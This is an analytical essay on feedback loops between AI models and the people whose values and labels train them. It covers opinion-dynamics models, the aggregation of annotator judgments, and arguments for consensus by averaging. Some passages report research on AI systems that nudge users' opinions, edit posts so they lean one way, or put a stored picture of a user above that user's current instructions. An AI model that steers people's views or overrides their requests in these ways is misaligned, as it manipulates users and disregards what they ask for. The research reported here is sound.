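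At 0.35 the model matches the user exactly, and a survey would probably find the user satisfied. But if the model had started at 0.9, the two would have converged at 0.875, so the point where they agree depends on the errors an early model happened to make.

Now suppose the model never learns and stays at 0.2, while the user's own experience draws them a tenth of the way back towards 0.8 each round. This user also settles at 0.35. If both users gave up the model, the first would stay at 0.35 and the second would return to 0.8. So to find out why feedback has stopped changing, a developer could ask some people to stop using the model for a while, and could give other groups models with different starting positions.

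Even a weak influence from outside the loop can determine the long-run outcome if the model keeps learning. If $b = 0.1$ as before and experience moves the user just 1% of the way towards 0.8 each round, the user and the model both reach about 0.36 within ten rounds. They then move slowly back towards 0.8 together, halving the remaining distance about every 280 rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves several results of this kind, showing that a small signal that doesn't depend on the model can overcome the model's strong influence on its own data, provided the training includes suitable normalisation or regularisation. The limit is reassuring, but 280 rounds is a long time if each round is a new release.

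Researchers call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it has shaped leaves it unchanged. The meeting points at 0.35 and 0.875 both qualify, so a developer can't use stability in this sense to tell which is better. Early proofs that retraining reaches such a point assumed that the model has little influence on people, an assumption that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls "patently false in practice". It instead proposes deploying a random mixture of models, which can always achieve stability efficiently. Sampling error is also harder to control when a model shapes its own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that errors in one round's estimate affect the next round's data, so a standard error calculated from the latest labels alone leaves out part of the uncertainty.

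### Personal assistants in a changing world

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put this loop into a world that changes. The three Google DeepMind researchers simulated 1,000 users, each with a personal AI assistant. A user's values are a list of 60 numbers, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for the user's own community. Four things change them at every step:

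- random exploration;
- a pull towards the average values of the user's neighbours in a social network;
- a pull towards the assistant's picture of the user's values;
- learning from experience, which pulls the user towards the values that would currently serve them best.

The paper calls those best values the environment. These values drift a little at each step, and in some runs they also jump, as they might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. The assistant keeps updating its picture of the user, as in the two-variable example. Users do better when their own values and the assistant's picture are close to the environment, and they use the assistant less when its picture of them is out of date.

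Let $a$ and $b$ mean what they did before, let $c$ be the strength of learning from experience, and suppose the environment moves in a straight line at speed $v$. Eventually the user and the assistant both move at speed $v$ too, some distance behind. The assistant covers a fraction $b$ of its distance from the user at each step, so that distance must be $v/b$. The assistant therefore drags the user back by $av/b$ per step. Experience has to make up for this as well as supplying the forward movement $v$, so the user's lag is

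$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{c}\left(v + \frac{a v}{b}\right) = \frac{v\,(a+b)}{b\,c}$$

The table uses the paper's equations and default settings ($b = 0.1$, $c = 0.05$, $v = 0.002$). The last column shows how long users take to halve their distance from the environment after it jumps and then stays still, if users and the assistant both start at the old best values.

| Assistant's pull ($a$) | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them | Steps to halve the distance |
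|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 80 |

The gap between user and assistant is the same in every row, so the assistant seems to fit equally well whether the user is 0.04 or 0.24 out of date. By the paper's formula, people use it more than 99% of the time in every case. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

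They also prove that any increase in the assistant's pull increases the total error. The assumptions almost guarantee this, because the environment is right by definition and the assistant can only pull people towards their past. They acknowledge that some changes in norms are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull towards older values might then protect people.

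In the simulations, stronger pulls also slowed recovery from shocks, especially when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1. After one extreme shock, users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly. The paper describes users with a pull of 0.5 as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. With the default settings, the equations imply that these users still had over a third of the way to go by then and would have recovered fully. An appendix proves that every such disturbance eventually dies away. Lock-in in the basic model is therefore a long delay, although steady drift can keep users behind permanently.

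People's values end up permanently displaced from where their experience would take them if part of the feedback loop doesn't learn. In one extension of the model, the developer's fixed values also pull on every assistant. Suppose experience draws one community towards +1 and another towards −1, the developer's values are at 0, and each assistant gives equal weight to its user and its developer. With the other settings at their defaults, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never speak to each other. This extension is closer to ordinary RLHF than the basic model is, because a reward model fitted to pooled labels pulls everybody's assistant in the same direction. Strong social influence has a similar effect, bringing all communities to the average of their environments, which may suit none of them.

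The environment can also change more slowly when users lag behind it, because norms and institutions partly follow what people already value. If institutions follow the population's average values with a strength of 0.05, society changes at half the pace that outside forces would otherwise set, even with no pull from assistants. With an assistant pull of 0.1, it changes at a third of that pace, and with a pull of 0.5, at a seventh.

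The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull when the user is far from the environment and restore it as the user catches up. In a simulated shock, this let a user move away from their old values, where a constant pull of 0.8 had kept them. With this change alone, however, the assistant's picture of the user stays at the old values and can pull the user back later, so a second version also speeds up the assistant's learning.

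Both versions require measuring how far the user's values are from the ones that would serve them best, which is a much harder problem than the lag. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals, and that adjusting rapidly might make it swing back and forth.

They chose all the values for people's susceptibility and held them constant. The paper does cite measurements of persuasion. In one experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. But neither experiment provides a value for $a$, which measures a pull back towards people's earlier beliefs, whereas those conversations moved people away from them.

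The model also assumes assistants carry out each request faithfully. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studies assistants whose accumulated picture of a user overrides the user's current instruction. Such an assistant would act on outdated values even if it never persuaded anyone.

### One model for everybody

Personal assistants can leave people's disagreements intact because each one tracks a different person, but a shared model gives everyone the same position to move towards. In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, Rodrigo (2025) simulated 500 people who listen only to those with similar opinions, then added an AI "oracle" that reports the group's average. When everyone took the report into account, they always reached consensus, even if they gave it only 1% of their attention.

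For example, with a tolerance of 0.4, Anna, whose opinion is 0.9, and Ben and Carol, whose opinions are both 0.3, would ignore each other forever. If an oracle reports the mean of 0.5 and each person gives it 1% weight, the gap of 0.6 between Anna and the other two shrinks by 1% a round. After 41 rounds it is below 0.4, so they start listening to one another, and in the next round all three are at 0.5. In Rodrigo's simulations, however, separate groups often survived when people consulted the oracle only if its report was already close to their own view.

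When everyone also had some evidence of the true answer, they all eventually reached it, but an oracle with a lot of weight could delay them. Opinions first gathered around the average and then moved slowly to the truth. The oracle was more useful when only some people had evidence, because it kept their opinions from moving away from everyone else's. Rodrigo chose all the attention weights, so these simulations show what could happen, but not how likely it is.

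*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends DeGroot's model to an AI that retrains on opinions it has already influenced. Each round, the AI's output is a mixture of its previous output and a weighted average of people's current estimates, and people give that output some weight when they update their estimates. People still reach consensus, but the AI changes how much influence each person has.

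Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol are estimating a fact with the attention weights from the main example, which led to 0.70. Each now gives 20% of their attention to an AI that trains equally on all three. If the AI retains 90% of its previous output each round, they agree at about 0.56. If it retains 10%, they agree at about 0.64. The simple mean, 0.5, is the best estimate when all three are equally reliable. The slower AI brings them closer to this mean because its output preserves more of the original estimates. The faster one soon trains on estimates that Anna has already influenced.

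The AI helps at both speeds in this example, where the training weights suit the network. Acemoglu and colleagues focus more on developers who don't know who listens to whom. They prove that no range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the plausible networks if the AI updates too quickly, but some weights do if it updates slowly enough. AIs trained on a particular community or topic are more dependable, and replacing them with a single general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

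Tomašev and colleagues want the AI to learn faster, and Acemoglu and colleagues want it to learn more slowly. They differ mainly because the right answer moves in Tomašev's model and stays fixed in Acemoglu's. For preferences, a developer has to decide whether the target should reflect people's views from before they used the model or their current views. Keeping old labels in the training data preserves the earlier views but makes the target slower to follow later ones.

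Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, consider a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the next model trains on those favourites, and users' tastes drift towards whatever the new model produces. If each model trains only on those favourites, any distinctive kind of output can take over, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and users' tastes. The model eventually produces only that kind, and users prefer it to everything else, but they could have ended up with a different favourite if another kind had started with such a lead.

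Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source gives the loop a single endpoint, wherever it starts. But that endpoint depends on the outside data, and Wei and colleagues present the choice of data as a way for developers to steer the result. A target can therefore be unique and stable without being one that users would have chosen. The theory also does not determine how fast tastes drift.

### When people count the same evidence twice

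Averaging models usually ignore how confident people are, but in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), confidence causes the problem. In the paper's model, users estimate an unknown quantity, and each gets a new, imperfect observation every round. They report their beliefs to one AI, which combines them and sends back the result. Every user treats that result as independent evidence, even though it contains their own earlier reports.

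Suppose there are $n$ users. The AI discounts the confidence of each user's report by a factor $u$, and users discount the confidence of the AI's report by a factor $h$. When a piece of evidence has gone from a user to the AI and back to all the users, it has $n \times u \times h$ times its original weight. If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight each round and the group approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of repeated evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything that comes later and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

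With 100 users, multiplying the number of users by the factors in both directions gives 0.81 if each factor is 0.09, and 1.21 if each is 0.11. After twenty round trips, a piece of evidence has 1.5% of its original weight in the first case and 45 times its original weight in the second. A large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people probably give each report less weight when there are more reports. Independent fact-checking would also make lock-in less likely. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure either factor in real people.

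Their simulation replaced users with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and had read all their opinions. The researchers again chose the level of trust, which they stated in the prompts. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. When the topic was whether history would judge that the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. An authority that simply averaged opinions would have kept the group near 0.5. Because the agents and the authority shared a model, its leanings may explain the shift, as model leanings seem to in other experiments on groups of agents.

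The paper's separate evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it turned downwards each time. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of an analysis that controlled for other factors pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

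WildChat records what people typed, but someone who raises fewer political topics may hold the same opinions as before. It doesn't show how much users trusted the models, or whether their conversations helped train the next version. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run.

### AI that edits what people say to one another

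A model can influence people without giving them its opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the text before and after the models' changes, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics, the models shifted posts in a consistent direction. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

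To find out what such edits might do to a whole network, the paper adapts the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people stay partly attached to their initial opinions. People now respond to the edited versions of one another's posts. In the simplest case, editing moves every expressed opinion a fraction $e$ of the way towards a fixed point. If everyone has the same attachment $\theta$ and receives as much attention as they give, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

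$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e}$$

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.4, the fixed point is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.1. One round of editing moves the average by 0.04. With an attachment of 0.3, the average eventually moves by about 0.08, which is 1.9 times the one-round shift. With an attachment of 0.1, it moves by about 0.19, or 4.7 times the one-round shift. With no attachment, everyone ends up at 0.8. The shifts accumulate because people revise their opinions after reading edited posts, and the AI then edits what they write next.

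Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the editing effects they had measured for the Gemma model. When 60% of users had their posts edited, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round. The editing effects and the network's links come from data, but the researchers chose the strength of people's attachment, the share who use the AI and the starting opinions. They also assumed that AI users always publish the edited version and that readers take it at face value. The formula shows how much the result depends on attachment, so 8.9 is not an estimate of what happens on Twitter.

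The AI in these simulations never retrains. Its fixed point works like a stubborn member of the group, which the paper calls an "invisible neighbor". A platform could still move that point by changing the AI's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. If such explanations change readers' opinions, a model trained on those readers' later feedback would partly reflect that instruction.

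## Whether the agreed target can be carried out

Even when feedback has stopped changing and a developer has a single target, that target may not be feasible. A feasible target is logically coherent, possible for a model to carry out, and acceptable to the people who must agree to it. Averaging positions that each meet all three requirements can still produce a target that fails one of them.

Averaging is guaranteed to keep a group inside the feasible set if and only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. For example, if one hiker passes a lake on the left and another passes it on the right, the average of their routes runs through the water. If some point between two feasible positions is infeasible, two people who start at those positions can reach it under some attention weights.

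### Yes-or-no judgments that contradict one another

Anna, Ben and Carol now have to judge whether a response is safe, whether it is helpful, and whether the model should give it. They agree that the model should give it if it is both safe and helpful, and otherwise withhold it.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
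| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each person is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the rule that all three accept. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on this problem, describes the same pattern of votes in a court. Most judges find that a contract forbade an act, and most find that the defendant did it, yet most find that he didn't break the contract.

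Large groups have the same problem. If 70% of annotators judge a response safe, 70% judge it helpful, and the two judgments are unrelated, only 49% judge it both safe and helpful.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider whether conflicting feedback could make a model behave inconsistently in this way. They argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual judgments into collective ones. It has uncovered such contradictions, along with majority cycles, and it also offers ways to deal with them. But it sets limits too. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining yes-or-no judgments on linked questions can do all of the following:

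- accept any consistent set of judgments from each person;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments;
- count everyone's votes equally;
- settle each question from the votes on that question alone, using the same rule for every question.

A developer therefore has to give something up, and the choice affects what the model does. If the developer counts only the votes on the final question, the model withholds the response. If the developer takes the majority verdicts on safety and helpfulness and infers the final answer from them, the model gives the response, although two of the three people wanted it withheld. Developers who score safety and helpfulness separately and release whatever passes both tests use the second procedure.

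One reader of the forum post objects that there is no real paradox, because each question has a different majority. On this view, the model should withhold the response because two people out of three want it withheld. That is a good answer if the model only has to act. But Pettit was concerned with bodies that also have to justify their decisions, such as awards panels and expert committees. A model trained on all three majority verdicts would similarly have to justify its decision if a user asked why it had refused.

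Averaging avoids the contradiction. If yes counts as a probability of 1 and no as 0, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are coherent, because they are the probabilities you would get by picking one of the three people at random and adopting all of that person's judgments. Coherent probabilities form a convex set, so averaging them always gives a coherent result. The contradiction appears only when someone rounds the averages to yes or no, and a stricter threshold for yes doesn't prevent it. With a 90% threshold, "safe" and "helpful" could each pass with 92% support while "safe and helpful" fails with 84%.

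Averaging can still lose a belief that everyone shares. Suppose Anna gives a 0.9 probability that a response is safe and 0.9 that it is helpful, while Ben gives 0.1 for each. Both think safety and helpfulness are unrelated, so Anna gives a 0.81 probability that the response is both safe and helpful, and Ben gives 0.01. The average of those is 0.41. But their average probabilities for safety and for helpfulness are each 0.5, so the probability of both would be only 0.25 if the two were unrelated. The averaged position is coherent, but it implies that the response is more likely to be helpful if it is safe, which neither Anna nor Ben believes.

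### What a target of 0.7 asks a model to do

Anna, Ben and Carol reached a consensus of 0.70 on blunt replies to complaints, but the model has to send an actual reply. If the only options are a blunt reply and a gentle one, 0.70 could mean blending the two, or choosing between them at random and sending the blunt one 70% of the time.

A reply that blends conflicting preferences may please nobody. One that criticises the customer and then apologises for it could annoy both people who like directness and people who like tact. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The average, 1960, is wrong on either view. A good reply would explain both dates, which averaging the years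 would never do.

A lottery is always possible in principle, because an average of policies is another policy. But none of the three annotators asked for a lottery, and it would treat two customers with the same complaint differently by chance. Separate draws can also conflict. If a model writes the day before the month in 70% of dates and draws afresh each time, two dates in the same document will follow different conventions 42% of the time, which is worse than using either convention throughout. Likewise, if a model drew separately from the averages of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in the safety example, its three answers would contradict one another 48% of the time. Making one draw for the whole document, or for all three questions, avoids these conflicts.

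Conitzer and colleagues see a case for choosing responses by lottery on controversial questions, where always giving the same answer would leave out considerations on one side. They suggest that people could choose among probability distributions over responses, though they acknowledge that these may be hard to compare. They also describe voting rules that pick several responses, which a developer could merge into one reply listing typical answers. Merging would suit a question about Malaysian history, but not a decision about a customer's refund, because a model can't both grant and refuse it.

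The annotators' scale ran from "never" to "always", so 0.7 could also mean replying bluntly to 70% of complaints, the ones that call for it. This may be closest to what people have in mind when they give such a rating, but the number doesn't specify which complaints those are. Anna, Ben and Carol could all agree on 0.7 while each thinking of a different 70%, and the complaints that all three want the model to answer bluntly could be as few as 10% of the total.

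A developer who does want the lottery also has to keep the temperature high enough that training doesn't remove it.

### Compromise within limits

People often have limits on what they will accept. Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2008), in *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks*, study a version of averaging that respects such limits. Each round, every member takes a weighted average of the positions they hear. If the result lies outside their own acceptable set, they move to the nearest point inside it:

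$$x_i(t+1) = P_{X_i}\Big[\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of positions that member $i$ accepts, and $P_{X_i}$ moves a position to the nearest point in that set. Nedić and colleagues had in mind applications such as motion planning, where each machine must stay within a certain region, but the rule could also describe people who will compromise only so far.

Members provably reach a consensus that everyone accepts if their acceptable sets are convex, include their own boundaries, and share at least one point. The proof also assumes that everyone receives as much attention as they give, that members keep hearing from one another, directly or through others, and that the weights they place on one another's views do not shrink toward zero.

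For example, suppose Anna, Ben and Carol start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and each gives equal weight to all three positions. Anna will accept nothing below 0.6, and Ben and Carol will accept nothing above 0.65. The first average is 0.5, so Ben and Carol move there, but Anna stops at 0.6. The next average is about 0.53, so Ben and Carol move there and Anna stays at 0.6. Ben and Carol keep closing a third of the remaining distance each round, and the group approaches a consensus at 0.6, instead of the 0.5 it would have reached without the limits.

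Anna has gained 0.1 by refusing to go below 0.6. If she had claimed that her minimum was 0.65, the others would have come up to 0.65. If she had claimed 0.7, there would have been no overlap, and the group would have ended in settled disagreement, with Anna at 0.7 and the others at 0.65. The procedure therefore rewards people for exaggerating their limits, as long as they don't exaggerate so much that agreement fails. (Without an overlap, Nedić and colleagues note, positions may also oscillate instead of settling.)

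The theorem doesn't determine where in the overlap the group will settle. With the attention weights from the main example, where Anna has the most influence, the original limits lead to 0.65 instead of 0.6. Those weights break the assumption about equal attention, but this group reaches consensus anyway. *Lyapunov Approach to Consensus Problems* (2014) notes that its results for the constrained version locate the consensus less precisely than those for plain averaging.

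Convexity matters here too, because the average of two acceptable positions may itself be unacceptable. Suppose Anna and Ben both accept a clearly blunt style (0.8 or above) and a clearly gentle one (0.2 or below), but reject anything in between. They start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each gives 70% of the weight to their own position. Their first averages are 0.66 and 0.34, so they move to the nearest styles they accept, 0.8 and 0.2. The next averages are 0.62 and 0.38, which send them back to 0.8 and 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Each would accept the other's position, so they could agree by tossing a coin to choose one, but averaging never brings them together.

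### How much people will accept

Chua and colleagues' study suggests that several responses to the same prompt are often acceptable. They recruited 20 Malaysians and used 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. For each prompt, three participants judged three AI-written responses and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A method that trains only towards the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

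This figure mostly reflects how often participants accepted responses, which was 65% of the time. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The result therefore shows that participants were fairly tolerant, but not that they agreed on which responses to tolerate. Their written reasons, which Chua and colleagues found included coherent local, practical and cultural grounds, are better evidence that the discarded responses made sense to them.

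The study also reports that picking a single winner per prompt made responses in position A look dominant. They won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall. Ties are common with only three judges. If acceptance were random and every tie went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 prompts, so its lead may come largely from how the analysis broke ties.

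Chua and colleagues didn't ask participants which response they preferred, so their results don't show that people readily accept responses they wouldn't have chosen, although people may well do so. An annotator who accepts two responses may like them equally or strongly prefer one. A better test would ask for both a ranking and a list of acceptable responses.

When two out of three people accept a response, the third may still reject it. A response that nobody rejects gets harder to find as the group grows. If ten people judged independently and each had a 65% chance of accepting a response, all ten would accept it only about 1% of the time. Real people probably agree more often than that, but for many contested prompts, a response acceptable to every user of a popular model may not exist.

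### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

So far the annotators have averaged each judgment separately. People also adjust their beliefs to fit one another, and Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, add this to the averaging model. For people with no attachment to their initial beliefs, the rule is

$$X(t+1) = W\, X(t)\, C^{\top}$$

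Each row of $X$ lists one person's certainty about several statements, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). $W$ holds the attention weights, as before. Each row of $C$ gives how much one belief depends on each of the others, and $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of $C$ so that the multiplication works.

Friedkin and colleagues' main example is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a speech to the UN Security Council, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, linked three claims: Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, the weapons were a present danger, and a preemptive invasion would be just. They simulated people who began fairly sure of the first claim, unsure about the danger, and doubtful that an invasion would be just. When the beliefs were independent, the group reached a separate consensus on each claim and still rejected the invasion. When the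 other two beliefs depended entirely on the claim about weapons, the group became confident of all three.

The simulated consensus is internally consistent, but it depends on the false claim that there were weapons. In the model, proof that there were none would lower people's confidence in all three statements. American opinion did turn against the war after investigators found no weapons. But the researchers chose the links and starting beliefs to illustrate this history, so the match doesn't test the model.

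Linked beliefs could also change what Anna, Ben and Carol do with the response in the table. If each person's belief about giving it depends half on safety and half on helpfulness, and attention weights are equal, all three reach 2/3 on every question after one round. Rounding then gives yes on every question, and the answers no longer contradict each other. The model therefore gives a response that two of the three originally wanted to withhold.

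But a half-and-half link differs from the rule they agreed on. Someone who is certain that a response is safe but unhelpful would put "give it" at 0.5 under the link and at 0 under the rule. The links describe how one belief influences another through weighted averages, which can't express "only if both".

People may also link their beliefs differently. Friedkin and colleagues simulated six policymakers, of whom three thought the case for war depended on the weapons and three didn't. One member who thought it did received 80% of each other member's attention, and the group quickly adopted that member's view. The researchers compare this to groupthink.

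Disagreement can last when people link the same issues in different ways. *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks* (2018) analyses how such differences affect where opinions settle. For example, Anna and Ben might agree that a response scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, while Anna thinks only helpfulness should decide whether the model gives it and Ben thinks only safety should. In this model, Anna's score for giving the response stays at 0.3 and Ben's stays at 0.9, however long they talk and however much attention they pay each other. Annotators can therefore agree completely about what a response is like and still disagree about whether the model should give it.

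### What it costs to agree

Reaching agreement may also take more communication than a group can manage. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication is needed for $N$ agents, either people or AI systems, to agree on $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents are unsure which situation they are in, and they start with different information and assign different probabilities to the situations. They count as agreeing when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values are very likely to differ by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

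Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication the agents need to reach agreement, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. This minimum applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek consensus on a small set of objectives.

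This bound isn't very demanding for a team of annotators. If we ignore the formula's unknown constant, 40 people with five objectives and a tolerance of 0.1 would need about 27,000 bits, or roughly three kilobytes. A million people would need about two megabytes each, which is much more demanding. The number of people is squared in the formula because every pair has to agree. A developer who only needs each person to agree with the model needs far fewer pairs to agree.

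The number of possible situations, $D$, can be a bigger obstacle. Nayebi proves a higher bound for methods in which each message changes the agents' beliefs by a limited amount and the agents first work out a shared set of starting probabilities. Unless their starting probabilities are already close, that bound grows in proportion to $D$ as well. Thirty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a billion situations. But these bounds are all for worst cases, and people who already share a language and a culture may need to say much less.

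Agreement is always possible in this model, but the guarantee is expensive. Nayebi's upper limit on the number of messages is proportional to

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

Reaching agreement by averaging takes much less work. If 40 annotators give equal weight to everyone, each can announce one number per objective and they will agree exactly after a single round. This doesn't contradict Nayebi's bounds, because his agents have a harder task. When they hear a number, they work out what the speaker must know, rule out situations that don't fit, and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. To do this, they have to know what information everyone else could have. DeGroot's annotators only average the numbers they hear with their own. They end up agreeing,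 but their shared position needn't be what any of them should expect given all the evidence.

Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal reasoners, it must be harder for real people. That follows if real people want the same kind of agreement, but a group that will accept an average can stop much sooner. His agents also share objectives and disagree only about which situation they are in. If Anna values bluntness and Ben values tact, their objectives differ, and they may still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

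## Whether a consensus reached by averaging has authority

Repeated averaging brings Anna, Ben and Carol to 0.70, but that alone gives none of them a reason to think 0.70 is right. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who built a philosophical theory on DeGroot's model in the 1970s and early 1980s, argued that people in this position ought to accept the result. If they are right, the consensus has authority over the people who reach it, because rejecting it would be irrational.

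Their argument is weak when the question has a right answer and stronger when people who care about one another need to decide something together. Ordinary annotation does not meet the argument's premises in either case, so any authority that pooled labels have must come from somewhere else.

### The argument for accepting the limit

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, set out the argument before criticising it. It has four steps:

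1. Members of a group give one another weights that express how much they respect one another's judgment.
2. Someone who respects another person's judgment should move towards it in proportion to that weight. Ben gives Anna 40%, so he should move from 0.3 to 0.54.
3. After this revision the members still disagree with people they respect, so they should revise again for the same reason.
4. The revisions end only when everyone holds the same position, so that position is the rational one for the group.

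Kelly (2006) summarises Lehrer as holding that people cannot rationally disagree if they share the same information and have even minimal respect for one another as judges.

This claim is stronger than saying that a group may use an average to make a decision, because Lehrer and Wagner wanted each member to adopt the result as their own view. In the limit, the members also agree on how much each person's starting position should count, so Ben and Carol would have to accept that Anna deserves two-thirds of the influence.

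### What the weights measure

Wagner described a weight as the share of a single vote that one member would grant another out of respect. Martini and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how to measure the share, or why people should combine opinions by arithmetic averaging. People could instead use a geometric average, which raises each position to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the same weights, repeated geometric averaging would bring Anna, Ben and Carol to a consensus of about 0.62.

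Lehrer (1983), in *Rationality as weighted averaging*, defends the arithmetic average with a theorem of Wagner's. The theorem applies when a group assigns probabilities to three or more alternatives, exactly one of which is true. If the group's probability for each alternative must depend only on the members' probabilities for that alternative, and must be zero when they all give zero, then the only possible methods are weighted arithmetic averages.

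The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it allows one person to have all the weight. It also requires at least three alternatives. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, note that many other methods meet the conditions when there are only two, as is usual when annotators compare a pair of responses.

In that paper, Lehrer and Wagner respond to Robert Laddaga, who had objected that averaging can destroy a shared belief that two things are unrelated, as it did earlier with Anna's and Ben's beliefs about safety and helpfulness. They prove that any method that meets the theorem's conditions and always preserves such beliefs must adopt one person's probabilities. They also argue that the loss seldom matters. Someone betting on a horse race may happen to choose odds that make "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins", but wouldn't care about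 keeping it that way. That argument works for horse races, but annotators who think that safety and helpfulness are unrelated have a belief about how responses behave, and they could reasonably object to losing it.

The theorem's first condition also excludes some sensible ways of learning from other people. In an example adapted from Bradley's *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (2007), Anna has checked that a response gets a date right, and Ben has checked that it gets a place right. Each knows which detail the other checked. Anna gives a 30% chance that the place is right, and Ben gives a 30% chance that the date is right, so both give a 30% chance that the response is fully right. Once they share their findings, both should be certain that it is, but any weighted average of their probabilities is still 30%.

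### Whether a member may give others no weight

Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini and colleagues reply that this argument is circular, because only someone who already accepts the model has to describe a refusal in terms of weights. They cite Kelly, who holds that disagreeing with an equally capable person doesn't oblige you to change your mind unless you have independent evidence that you are the one who is wrong.

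Martini and colleagues also offer Lehrer a better argument. Suppose Ben says, "My rating is 0.3, but Anna, who is usually right about these things, says 0.9." He is a little like someone who says it is raining but he doesn't believe it, so he has to change something. He could move towards Anna's rating, but he could also decide that she is less reliable than he thought. They point out that if everyone did the latter, the group would never reach a decision. That is a good reason for the group to have some procedure, but it isn't evidence that 0.70 is correct.

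According to Bradley, giving someone no weight amounts to thinking that their opinions are unrelated to the truth. But if Anna and Ben agree and Anna then makes one further observation, Ben should usually adopt her new view completely. In the model, this means that Ben gives himself no weight, although he has no reason to think his own judgment worthless. Someone with a known bias might deserve a negative weight, which the model doesn't allow.

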